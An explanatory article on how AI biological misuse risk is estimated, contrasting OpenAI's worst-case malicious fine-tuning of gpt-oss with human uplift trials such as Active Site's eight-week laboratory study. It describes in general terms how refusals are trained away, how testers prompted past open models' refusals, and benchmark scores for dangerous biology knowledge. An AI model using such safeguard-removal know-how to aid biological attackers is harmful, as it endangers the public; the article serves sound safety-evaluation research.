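# Worst-case and current-model estimates of biological misuse risk in AI policy

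## What does an estimate of AI biological risk estimate?

In AI policy, biological misuse risk is the risk that someone will use an AI system to help make or release a disease agent or toxin on purpose. These systems are mostly large language models, the general-purpose programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can explain laboratory methods, suggest why an experiment failed and help plan long projects. Since 2023, companies, governments and independent researchers have been trying to estimate how much that help would benefit an attacker. Their estimates inform decisions about whether to release a model, which requests it should refuse and who may use it without restrictions. The estimates vary widely, and much of the variation comes from assumptions the testers made before running any tests.

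Two studies from the summer of 2025 show how widely those assumptions can differ. Both involved o3, then one of OpenAI's most capable models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at OpenAI trained gpt-oss, a model the company was about to let anyone download, to be as dangerous as they could make it, and then compared it with o3. The team concluded that gpt-oss would add little to the biological abilities of models already in circulation. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the research group Active Site observed 153 novices working in a laboratory for eight weeks. About half had o3 and other leading chatbots as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. The researchers found no significant difference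 in how many people in each group finished the main sequence of tasks.

The two findings are about different things, though both sound reassuring. OpenAI's engineers studied what a well-funded attacker could get out of a model by retraining it, and their study included no laboratory work. The Active Site researchers studied what beginners could get out of existing models by asking them questions. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of "worst-case frontier risk", a phrase for which they cite the OpenAI paper, or of what happens when developers build more software and tools on top of the models.

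Wallace and colleagues measured capability, meaning how well a model performs on tests. Hong and colleagues measured uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with a stated alternative, usually the internet alone. Neither measurement is strictly an estimate of risk, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international review of the evidence, defines as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Wallace and colleagues leave the final judgement of risk to a wider process inside OpenAI. Estimating the probability of harm from either measurement requires assumptions about how many people would try to cause it, what materials they could obtain and what else might stop them.

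### Seven things to fix

Any estimate of AI biological risk depends on seven choices, stated or not, about the model, the state of its safeguards, the user, the tools, the task, the comparison and the date. Companies often leave some of these out of their published test results. After consulting 23 experts, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. Much of the standard covers these items, including the exact version of the model, the safeguards active during the test, the tools available and the human baseline.

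**The model.** Policy documents usually speak of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, so a model loses the label as better ones appear. Frontier models can be closed or open-weight. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, where the company can monitor how people use it and change the rules. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download, run and alter, and no one can recall it afterwards. Wallace and colleagues object to earlier assessments of open-weight models because the developers reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests, although an attacker could retrain it not to refuse. A study can also involve more than one model. In the Active Site trial, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out while the participants were still at work, and the chatbot group received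 both.

**Safeguards.** Developers train models to refuse some requests, and many also run classifiers, separate programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous content. For testing, they often keep a helpful-only model, a version that does not refuse requests and is not sold to customers. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that testing without safeguards gives a more accurate picture of the most the technology can do. A helpful-only model can also stand in for a normal one whose safeguards an attacker has bypassed. McCaslin and colleagues add that a company that reports only results with safeguards on will make its model look safer than it would be once somebody bypasses them.

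A helpful-only score is not always an upper bound, though. McCaslin and colleagues point out that on two chemical and biological tests of OpenAI's earlier o1 model, the version with safeguards scored higher than the version without, perhaps because the extra training to stop refusals had made the latter less capable. Anthropic reports a similar problem in the system card (the report that accompanies a release) for its 2026 models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A helpful-only version occasionally refused or underperformed on biology tasks, though the company thinks the effect is too small to change its conclusions.

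An estimate depends partly on who is using the model, because a novice, a biology graduate and a virologist will get different help from the same chatbot. More knowledge can mean more benefit, up to a point. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they ask sharper questions and can judge the answers. Much of the difference between users comes from elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability through prompting, training, tools or extra computation. Elicitation can matter as much as the choice of model. McCaslin and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which single elicitation techniques raised a model's scores enough to rival those of significantly larger models. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise and a computing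 budget in the millions of dollars, while the participants in Active Site's study did their own elicitation after a four-hour introduction to chatbots.

For an open-weight model, the estimate may involve two people, one who alters the model and another who misuses it. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their training data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. But a novice would not need that expertise if someone skilled had already altered the model and posted it online, as people have done with many "uncensored" open models.

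**Tools.** A model is usually part of a larger system. Scaffolding, the software built around a model to help it with a task, may let it search the web, run code, operate specialised biological AI models or work for hours as an agent, a system that pursues a goal with little supervision. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, raises the possibility that agents combined with biological tools have abilities that testers would miss if they examined each part alone.

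**The task.** An earlier Frontier Model Forum taxonomy of biological safety tests distinguishes benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing models; red-team exercises, in which people probe a model as an adversary would; and controlled studies, which compare people who have the model with people who do not. Benchmarks are cheap and repeatable, but many consist of single questions, and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) argues that such tests probably understate the help a person could get over a long conversation. They can also overstate the help, since answering a question about a procedure is easier than carrying it out. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) therefore separates uplift in laboratory work from uplift in knowledge. The difference can be large. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*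 cites a trial in which novices with chatbots were 4.16 times more accurate than an internet-only group on tasks done at a computer, a much stronger effect than any laboratory trial has found. Almost every task is also a stand-in, because weapons treaties, national security law and the danger of publishing the results lead researchers to use harmless procedures that resemble the ones they worry about.

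Uplift can only be measured against a stated alternative. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 beginners complete a harmless stand-in task using the online resources of 2021, 50 using the chatbots already on the market, and 60 using a new model. The new model triples the success rate compared with the 2021 resources, but raises it by only a fifth compared with existing chatbots. The smaller increase is the relevant one for marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what existing models and other sources already make possible.

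Companies have chosen different baselines. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* shows that in May 2025 OpenAI was comparing its models with the tools available in 2021 and Anthropic with online resources as of 2023, while Amazon used whatever other research and tools were publicly available. If each release is compared only with the one before, ten releases could each add a little risk and pass as harmless while the total kept climbing. A fixed year guards against this, but the Forum concedes that it may prove too rigid as the world around the model changes. The marginal figure seems more natural for a decision about one release, but it is a poor guide to how worried a government should be.

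A result applies to a particular date, because models improve, users gain experience and the alternatives get better. Hong and colleagues put "Mid-2025" in their title, and their fieldwork was six months old when they published in February 2026. Companies also change the standards they use to interpret such results. Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for help with novel weapons in May of that year, so judgements made before and after the change are not quite comparable.

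### Three kinds of estimate

Most published work roughly fits one of three combinations of these choices. A worst-case estimate describes the most a capable attacker could get from a model with its refusals removed and its abilities deliberately raised. A current-model estimate describes how much the models available on a given date add to what typical users can do. A tool-augmented estimate covers a model connected to other software.

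| | Worst-case | Current-model | Tool-augmented |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | One model, often just before release | The models on offer during the study | One or more models inside a larger system |
| **Safeguards** | None | Those users meet, or some of them | Varies; tools may weaken them |
| **User** | A skilled attacker with money | Typical users, often novices | A novice or expert directing an agent, or no one |
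| **Tools** | Whatever raises the score, such as web browsing | A chat window and the internet | Agents, search, biological AI models, laboratory automation |
| **Task** | Benchmarks and expert-rated plans | Harmless planning, computer or laboratory work | Long chains of linked steps |
| **Comparison** | Other models and human experts | Similar people with the internet alone | The bare model, or human experts |
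| **Date** | Release, with an eye to later misuse | The weeks of the study | The newest part of the system |

Some studies combine features of the worst-case and current-model estimates in the table. Anthropic has run trials in which participants spent up to two days drafting a hypothetical plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with only the internet and some with a version of Claude that had no safeguards. Removing the safeguards is a worst-case assumption, but comparing the model with the internet alone is typical of a current-model study. The Active Site trial is also mixed, because the organisers had the safety classifiers switched off, so its novices faced fewer obstacles than a member of the public would have. The worst case also depends on the assumed attacker. Wallace and colleagues assumed one who could retrain gpt-oss but could not build a comparable model from scratch, as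 a government could.

### Novices and known agents, experts and new ones

The choice of user goes together with a choice of threat model, which describes who might attack and how. Two threat models dominate the field. In the novice threat model, people with limited training use AI to make and deploy a known biological agent. The AI supplies knowledge and troubleshooting that they lack, and the main worry is that many more people become able to do harm. In the expert threat model, trained people use AI to develop a new agent. Fewer people could do this, but the agent might do more damage than any known one.

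Companies use these threat models to define capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that a company or rule has specified in advance as requiring stronger safeguards. A threshold could instead set a maximum tolerable probability of disaster, which would be more direct, but the Frontier Model Forum considers that too hard to measure reliably. Anthropic calls its threshold for the novice case CB-1. A model meets it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. The threshold for the expert case, CB-2, depends on whether a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit.

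Evidence on one threat model may have little bearing on the other. For example, a trial with beginners cannot show whether a model would help a virologist. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 did not reach CB-2 partly because it had few novel ideas and poor strategic judgement, failings that matter much less to somebody copying a known agent. The model also makes mistakes that only an expert would catch, which probably hurt beginners more than experts. A model below the threshold can still help attackers. Anthropic placed an earlier model, Mythos 5, below CB-2 but stated that, without safeguards, it could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers.

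In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum found that companies fully agreed only on the importance of measuring how much AI helps low-skilled actors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers still disagree about whether AI mainly makes skilled attackers more efficient or enables attacks by people who had no skill before. This disagreement is harder to settle because organizations use the word "novice" differently. OpenAI's threshold used it for anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Active Site admitted people to its study if they had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, and about a fifth of them came from the humanities or other non-scientific fields.

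### The same model, current and frontier

Worst-case or "frontier" estimates often concern the same model as current-model estimates, rather than a stronger future system. In June 2025, o3 was both current, in that anyone could subscribe to it, and at the frontier. Active Site gave it to beginners as one of several chatbots. Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only version to represent what an attacker might achieve by tricking the ordinary version or by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts.

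How dangerous o3 appears therefore depends on the choices made. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that o3 outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. OpenAI had placed it below its "High" threshold, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Beginners with access to o3 and its rivals completed the Active Site sequence no more often than those without access. These statements are consistent because each concerns a different task, user or comparison.

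Anthropic gives the two conditions separate names. Claude Fable 5.1 has safeguards and matches what the general public uses, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has no safeguards and shows the underlying capabilities. The company states throughout its system card which one it tested.

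## How is a worst-case estimate made?

A test of a model as released measures its knowledge and its refusals together, so it can understate how much the model could help an attacker who removes the refusals. One test in the gpt-oss study asks for long written answers about making biological threats. The version OpenAI planned to release scored zero because it refused to answer, which is useful evidence about its safeguards. A copy that Wallace and colleagues trained not to refuse scored 62.5%, about three times OpenAI's rough figure for human experts.

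Safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models, which attackers may also study to find weaknesses in similar closed models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues compared two families of open models, ranging from half a billion to 405 billion parameters, with and without their safeguards. The gap in dangerous capabilities between the two versions was wider for larger models, so tests of released versions probably become more misleading as models improve.

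The results of refusal tests also depend on how hard the tester tries to get an answer. In 2026 the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point asked 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, each question once, with no follow-up. The researchers call all their figures lower bounds. Some open-weight models, however, answer with little effort from the tester. In *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risk, reports that even the most cautious open-weight model refused fewer than half of the prompts about dangerous biological topics.

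The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that developers consider all the altered versions of a model that might appear after release, not only the one they ship. It treats the results of ordinary question-and-answer tests as a lower bound on the worst case. It also recommends that developers release an open-weight model only after testing it under adversarial fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further, as an attacker would.

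### Helpful-only versions as a stand-in

For a closed model such as o3, Wallace and colleagues treat the helpful-only version as an approximate upper bound on what an attacker could get by defeating the safeguards. This probably overestimates what an attacker could get, because attempts to trick the model sometimes fail and the company can watch for them.

A helpful-only version of an open-weight model is closer to a starting point than a worst case, because an attacker can keep training it. In the gpt-oss study, later training and web browsing raised the helpful-only scores by 2 to 9 percentage points on OpenAI's four main biology tests. Removing refusals may also reduce some abilities. On one test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, gpt-oss scored 26.5% as released and 22.5% once it had stopped refusing. The difference is about four questions in 108, so it could be chance, but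 it resembles the drop that McCaslin and colleagues noticed in OpenAI's o1.

### The assumed attacker

OpenAI calls its method malicious fine-tuning. The company assumes an attacker who has good training infrastructure and can collect specialist data, and who can retrain gpt-oss but not build an equivalent model.

The attacker's seven-figure computing budget is in the same range as the cost of the training run for the larger gpt-oss model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the technical document that accompanied the release, puts that run at 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors, or about $4 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The attacker probably differs from the model's developer in lacking the expertise, the data and the money for all the experiments that come before a successful run.

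The study leaves out some people who could do more. METR (2025), a research group that evaluates AI models and reviewed OpenAI's method before the release, gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own research and then publishes the result. OpenAI treated this as outside the threat model. This seems a significant omission because such a company might have better data than any attacker and no reason to hide its work. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous abilities could arise as a by-product of training for ordinary science.

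### Two stages of training

The engineers began by training gpt-oss to comply with requests it would normally refuse. Its refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly 0%, and they report that its performance on general benchmarks held up.

The engineers then tried to make the model better at biology. They trained it to use a web browser while solving problems, because earlier OpenAI models had done much better on biological risk tests when they could browse. They also trained it on specialist biology material, including exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, the skill in which early experiments had shown it was furthest behind human experts. The training system was the same one OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. The engineers described the process only in general terms and did not release the altered versions.

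### Tests and comparison models

OpenAI relied mainly on four written tests. The tacit knowledge test has multiple-choice questions about things people usually learn only by working in a field. The long-form questions cover five stages of creating a biological threat. Each ProtocolQA question contains a common published procedure with a serious mistake introduced and a description of what went wrong in the laboratory. The task is to explain how to fix it. TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI created for this study, is similar but uses procedures that scientists with PhDs had carried out themselves and that are not available online.

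The team compared the results with those of a helpful-only o3 and three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The open-weight models had no browser and no malicious fine-tuning, though the testers used special prompts to get past their refusals. All scores in the table are percentages.

| | Tacit knowledge | Long-form questions | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
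|---|---|---|---|---|
| **gpt-oss as released** | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| **Refusals removed** | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| **Refusals removed, with browsing** | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| **The same, with extra biology training** | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| **DeepSeek R1-0528** | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| **Kimi K2** | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| **Qwen3 Thinking** | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
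| **o3, helpful-only, with browsing** | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| **Human experts** | 63 (80th percentile); 80 (consensus) | about 20 | 42 (median); 54 (consensus) | 36.4 (80th percentile) |

The expert consensus score on the tacit knowledge test uses the most common expert answer to each question, so it is higher than most individual experts would achieve.

### Where the gains came from

Browsing helped most with tacit knowledge, adding 8.4 points, probably because some of those questions require finding out who wrote obscure papers. It added 4.4 points on the long-form questions and 3.1 on ProtocolQA, but less than one on TroubleshootingBench, whose procedures are not on the web. The extra biology training added 4.6 points on the long-form questions and much less elsewhere.

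The gains over the released model look even smaller. Apart from the long-form questions, which the released model refused, only the tacit knowledge score rose by more than three points over the whole process. The ProtocolQA score rose by 1.7 points in total, or about two questions, even though the engineers had designed some of the training for the skill it tests.

SecureBio ran four further tests, and the results followed a similar pattern. Browsing raised scores for knowledge of human pathogens from about 49% to 54% and for rare expert knowledge from 42% to about 50%. It made almost no difference in molecular biology and seems to have lowered the score for virology troubleshooting. The extra biology training raised none of the four scores by as much as a point. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the overall improvement in biology to the browser and the removal of refusals. When they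 tried to improve the model's hacking abilities, they gained very little, partly because gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests and browsing rarely helped with them.

### How gpt-oss compared

The fully trained gpt-oss scored 11 points below o3 on ProtocolQA, 6.5 points below it on TroubleshootingBench and almost the same on the long-form questions. The two models are best treated as tied on tacit knowledge, because the gap is only about a point and the sources disagree on which model leads. The written account puts gpt-oss one point ahead, the scores in the table put it about a point behind, and OpenAI's model card ranks o3 first.

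The altered gpt-oss and o3 performed about equally on average across SecureBio's four tests. SecureBio also tried longer design tasks, agent-based challenges and manual red-teaming, where it judged the altered gpt-oss to be less reliable than o3 and to produce shallower work. Question sets alone may therefore make the two models look more alike than they would be in extended use.

On tacit knowledge and ProtocolQA, gpt-oss scored slightly higher than the other open models. DeepSeek and Qwen3 scored higher on the long-form questions without any special training, although Wallace and colleagues consider the differences within the noise. On TroubleshootingBench, however, even the released gpt-oss beat every other open model by more than four points, a lead the team reports as statistically significant. Models are least likely to have seen the answers to this test, so the lead deserves some weight.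 The general conclusion is that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities of open models but did not advance them substantially. This is a fair summary of the four tests together, but it is less convincing for practical troubleshooting, which may be the skill a beginner most needs help with.

No model reached the expert scores on either test of finding mistakes in procedures. Every model that answered the long-form questions scored at least three times the expert estimate.

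### Why o3's rating mattered

OpenAI had classified o3 as below its "High" threshold for biology. If the most dangerous version of gpt-oss that OpenAI's engineers could produce was no better than o3, then gpt-oss should be below the threshold too. This argument is about absolute capability, and it depends on o3's rating being correct.

That rating was close. METR describes o3 as near the High threshold and points out that it had already beaten expert baselines on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, so METR's reviewers focused on the fourth, ProtocolQA. Of its 108 questions, o3 answered about three fewer correctly than the median expert and 16 fewer than the expert consensus. It also fell short on the new TroubleshootingBench, by roughly two questions out of 52. The altered gpt-oss was about 15 questions behind the median expert on ProtocolQA. The evidence of lagging behind experts at this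 skill is therefore stronger for gpt-oss than for o3, and OpenAI might have done better to rely on the gpt-oss result directly.

It is hard to check how OpenAI weighed these scores. METR asked for clear criteria for a High rating, including which expert baselines a model would have to exceed. The choice of baseline matters because the altered gpt-oss beat the 80th-percentile expert on tacit knowledge but not the expert consensus. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement and has internal thresholds, fixed in advance, but did not share them. It also describes the 54% ProtocolQA baseline as an 80th-percentile score in the research paper but as a consensus score in the model card.

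A comparison with o3 is also a poor measure of marginal risk. The public could use o3 only with its safeguards on and OpenAI watching for misuse, whereas anyone could run an altered gpt-oss in private. Someone who had failed to get past o3's safeguards would gain something from gpt-oss even if it were slightly less capable. A comparison with other open-weight models is a better measure of the risk the release added, and Wallace and colleagues say they gave this kind of comparison more weight than OpenAI had for earlier releases.

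### What outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method. They saw an early draft, details of the training data and results from a trial run on another model, o4-mini. By OpenAI's count, they made 22 recommendations, and it acted on 11. Some of these led OpenAI to improve the method by correcting a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated the models' performance, adding training on finding mistakes in procedures, and creating TroubleshootingBench, a test whose answers no model could look up.

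OpenAI turned down a request to let the model make several attempts on every test and keep the best, because it expected little benefit. It also kept ProtocolQA despite advice to drop the test for covering real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI agreed that the test had limitations but argued that removing it would leave a major gap.

The review was narrower than an independent audit. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says the approval process led to one material edit but did not change its conclusions. Recommendations were in scope only if OpenAI could carry them out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the model was a good idea. Of its own six high-urgency recommendations, METR considers five implemented and one, on the criteria for a High rating, only partly addressed.

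### Can an upper bound be known?

A high score shows that a model can do at least that well with some method. Establishing an upper bound would require showing that no method available to the attacker would do better, which no finite set of experiments can do. Malicious fine-tuning gives a higher and more realistic lower bound than testing the released version. How close this bound comes to the model's true maximum depends on how many good methods the testers tried.

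In biology, Wallace and colleagues tried mainly one kind of training, combined with browsing. They list several reasons they may have fallen short of the worst case, including that their training sets were small and incomplete, their tools were simple, and they used no specialised software or help from other models. In the model card, OpenAI describes its cybersecurity results as probable lower bounds, because better elicitation could substantially raise them. The same reasoning applies to the biology results, although OpenAI presents those as tests of "upper-bound capabilities".

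Some evidence suggests that the scores were levelling off. The engineers had several copies of the model answer each multiple-choice question independently and took the most popular answer, but this did not improve the scores. The small gains from the extra biology training could also mean that the model was near its limit, but mediocre training data would explain them equally well, and the study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

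Another uncertainty is how much attackers could gain by training a model on knowledge its developer left out. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of the text it used to build gpt-oss, and had roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. Its engineers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, whose biology data they had not halved, and found similar performance on biology tests. They suggest that attackers might therefore gain little, at least quickly, by training gpt-oss on more biology. However, the comparison tested only the effect of halving the datasets, not of restoring the hazardous documents, which Wallace and colleagues list as a possible source of further gains. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that in biological AI models, which learn from DNA and protein data rather than ordinary text, harmful knowledge can persist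 despite filtering and that researchers could recover it.

The estimate could also be too high for a real attacker. OpenAI's engineers had one of the best training systems in the world, internal datasets built with biosecurity experts, and o3 to help make training material. Few criminals would have any of these, whatever their budget, so the result is more reassuring about attackers in August 2025 than a test by a less capable team would have been. It becomes less reassuring over time because good training methods spread and become cheaper while the downloaded model remains available.

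### Untreated rivals and written tests

Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss but not the other open-weight models they compared it with, DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen3, so they say they are underestimating what those models could do at worst. A fair comparison would probably have narrowed or removed gpt-oss's lead, which would strengthen the claim that gpt-oss added little. As a partial check, they used SecureBio's questions to test Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product apparently built on DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. The altered gpt-oss beat it by only about 3 to 5 points on average.

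The study retrained only gpt-oss, so it did not measure how dangerous the best open-weight model could become. If DeepSeek and Qwen3 could already match the retrained gpt-oss on the long-form questions, they might have exceeded it after similar training. The finding that gpt-oss added little could be true even if all of these models are capable enough to be a concern.

Test scores also leave out differences that would matter to an attacker. Examples from Wallace and colleagues are how easily someone can retrain or run a model and how often it invents facts. The larger gpt-oss fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, which could make it more convenient than a rival model with the same score.

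Every biology score in the study comes from written or multiple-choice answers, mostly to harmless stand-in questions, with no laboratory work. A model that finds a planted mistake in a written procedure may be little use to someone with poor technique, contaminated samples or no idea which detail to mention. gpt-oss also handles only text, so it cannot process a photograph of a failed experiment. The study may therefore underestimate the highest score an attacker could get from gpt-oss, yet overestimate how much that score would help in practice. These errors may not cancel out, and the study gives no way to estimate the size of either.

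### How quickly the comparison aged

The open models available for comparison changed during the work. SecureBio began with DeepSeek R1-0528, the strongest open model at the time, and the altered gpt-oss generally did better. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking then came out, and OpenAI found them competitive with the altered gpt-oss. Within weeks, the altered gpt-oss went from a model that might have extended what open models could do to one of several at about the same level.

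By 2026, o3 was no longer a demanding standard. In April, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 with its biology filters off. SecureBio reported that the model scored 52% on the full virology troubleshooting test, higher than every human expert in the comparison group. In its work on BioTIER, SecureBio estimated that closed models led open ones by only about four months.

Wallace and colleagues had warned that, if progress continued, even small open-weight models might reach the High threshold. Their scores for gpt-oss are still useful as a minimum for what that model can do, but their comparison with rival models applies only to those available in August 2025. To assess a newer open-weight model, a developer would have to repeat the retraining and choose new rivals for comparison, preferably retraining them in the same way.

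## What have trials with people and existing models found?

Written tests of a model leave out the person using it, so a current-model estimate needs trials with people. Early trials assessed only written plans and answers. In 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the research organisation RAND found no significant difference between attack plans from teams with a chatbot and teams with only the internet. The same year, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 slightly improved written answers in a trial with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, but the gains were not statistically significant.

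### The Active Site trial

Active Site's trial went further by having participants do the laboratory work. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates and about half from biological subjects. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they came to a laboratory for four hours each weekday. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use chatbots and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The chatbot group could use any of the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without safety classifiers. The internet group could search, watch videos and read forums, but network filters blocked AI tools. Neither group could ask other people for help online.

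The participants worked alone towards goals that the organisers described only in outline. They had safety training but no instruction in laboratory methods. They had to work out which procedures to follow and which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could attempt each task as often as they liked. Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence: keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The other two were a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid and a final exercise in measuring RNA. Scientists judged whether each sample met the standard for success without knowing which group it came from. The organisers relaxed the standard for virus production after the laboratory work ended, but before the analysts knew who had been in which group.

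Four people with chatbots and five with only the internet completed the core sequence. Active Site also published success rates for each task.

| | Chatbots and internet (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| **Core sequence** | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| **Measuring small volumes** | 82% | 78% |
| **Cell culture** | 69% | 55% |
| **DNA assembly** | 16% | 18% |
| **Virus production** | 18% | 12% |
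| **RNA measurement** | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, with a P value of 0.059, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, and it is the best supported of the possible benefits in the trial. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of the chatbot group succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of the internet group, which is a significant difference. This evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because attendance could have depended on how well people were doing, so the two groups may no longer have been alike. The researchers also tested several tasks without adjusting for the chance that one would look significant by luck. Among all participants, the chatbot group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, and with fewer attempts.

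### Progress short of completion

Completion rates are a crude measure when hardly anyone finishes, so Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The chatbot group was ahead at every step except the last step of DNA assembly. Depending on the task, the researchers estimated an 81% to 96% probability that chatbots helped people get further.

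The results for the 21 steps overlap, because anyone who reached the fourth step of a task was also counted as reaching the first three. If chatbots only helped people begin, an early lead could persist through the later steps without more help. Something like this may have happened in DNA assembly. People with chatbots submitted their first request for materials sooner, but they asked for the correct materials at about the same rate as the internet group and were slightly less likely to finish.

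Help with getting started could still matter. Hong and colleagues suggest that people who get further in eight weeks may be more likely to finish eventually. This seems plausible for someone with no deadline, but the trial ended too soon to test it.

### What nine completions can rule out

Only nine people in the trial completed the core sequence, so luck could easily have hidden a real difference. Two more successes in the chatbot group would have put it ahead. The completion rate with chatbots was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with chatbots either cutting the rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

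A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues calculated their trial's power afterwards, using the internet group's completion rate of 6.6%. The trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion (the number of successes divided by the number of failures), which would have raised the completion rate to about 12%. Even for a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17%, the power was 73%.

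Based on pilot work, the organisers expected completion rates of about 19% without chatbots and 40% with them. At those rates, a trial of 150 people would have had a 90% chance of detecting the difference. But the tasks were far harder for beginners than the organisers or outside forecasters had expected, so the trial was much less likely to detect a difference than planned.

The trial is more informative about how often beginners fail. Of the 77 people with the best chatbots of mid-2025, 73 did not complete the core sequence, even though the organisers supplied the laboratory and the materials. A real attacker would have to obtain both and also combine the separate tasks into one project, which the participants never did. But an attacker might have more time than the trial's 156 hours, or someone to ask for help.

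### What the pooled estimate adds

Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a single statistical model. The model accounts for differences in task difficulty and in people's skill, and it uses the results for each task to inform the estimates for the others. For the core sequence, the estimated success rate is 1.32 times as high with chatbots as without them, with a 95% credible interval of 0.69 to 2.35. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that range. For a "typical" task of the same kind, the estimate is 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

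The often-quoted figure of 1.4 is an estimate for a single typical task, and the figure for completing the whole sequence is slightly lower. Both intervals include 1, which would mean no effect, but the model's estimated probability that chatbots help is 78% for the core sequence and about 86% for a typical task.

Pooling raised the central estimate more than it lowered the upper limit, which fell only from 2.62 in the simple comparison of completions to 2.35. The more elaborate model therefore adds little information about how bad the effect could be. It mainly shows that the slight disadvantage in completions was probably due to chance.

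The estimate also relies on chatbots having broadly similar effects on different tasks. More than three-quarters of individual task successes came from the two easiest tasks, measuring small volumes and cell culture. If chatbots help with routine handling but not with designing DNA, or the reverse, results from the easy tasks could be a poor guide to the hard ones. The figure for a typical task also depends on the five tasks being a fair sample of the work involved in making a virus. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, although the alternative models they tried gave similar pooled results.

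They conclude that the uplift for an average task is probably modest and that an effect above 2.6-fold is unlikely. That conclusion is reasonable for beginners using mid-2025 models in these conditions. But a 2.35-fold uplift, the upper limit for the core sequence, would still mean roughly 15 successes per 100 beginners instead of 6 or 7, which a risk assessor might not call modest.

### A much larger effect at the computer

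*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, also appeared in February 2026, and its results were very different. Participants used many of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, but did all their work at a computer. Ten people from non-scientific fields answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without the models. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one computing task each, with or without the models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

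Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. The study's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. The equivalent odds ratio for the improvement in cell culture in the Active Site trial was about 1.8. The gap between the two trials is large on either measure, but smaller than it appears when 4.16 is compared with 1.4.

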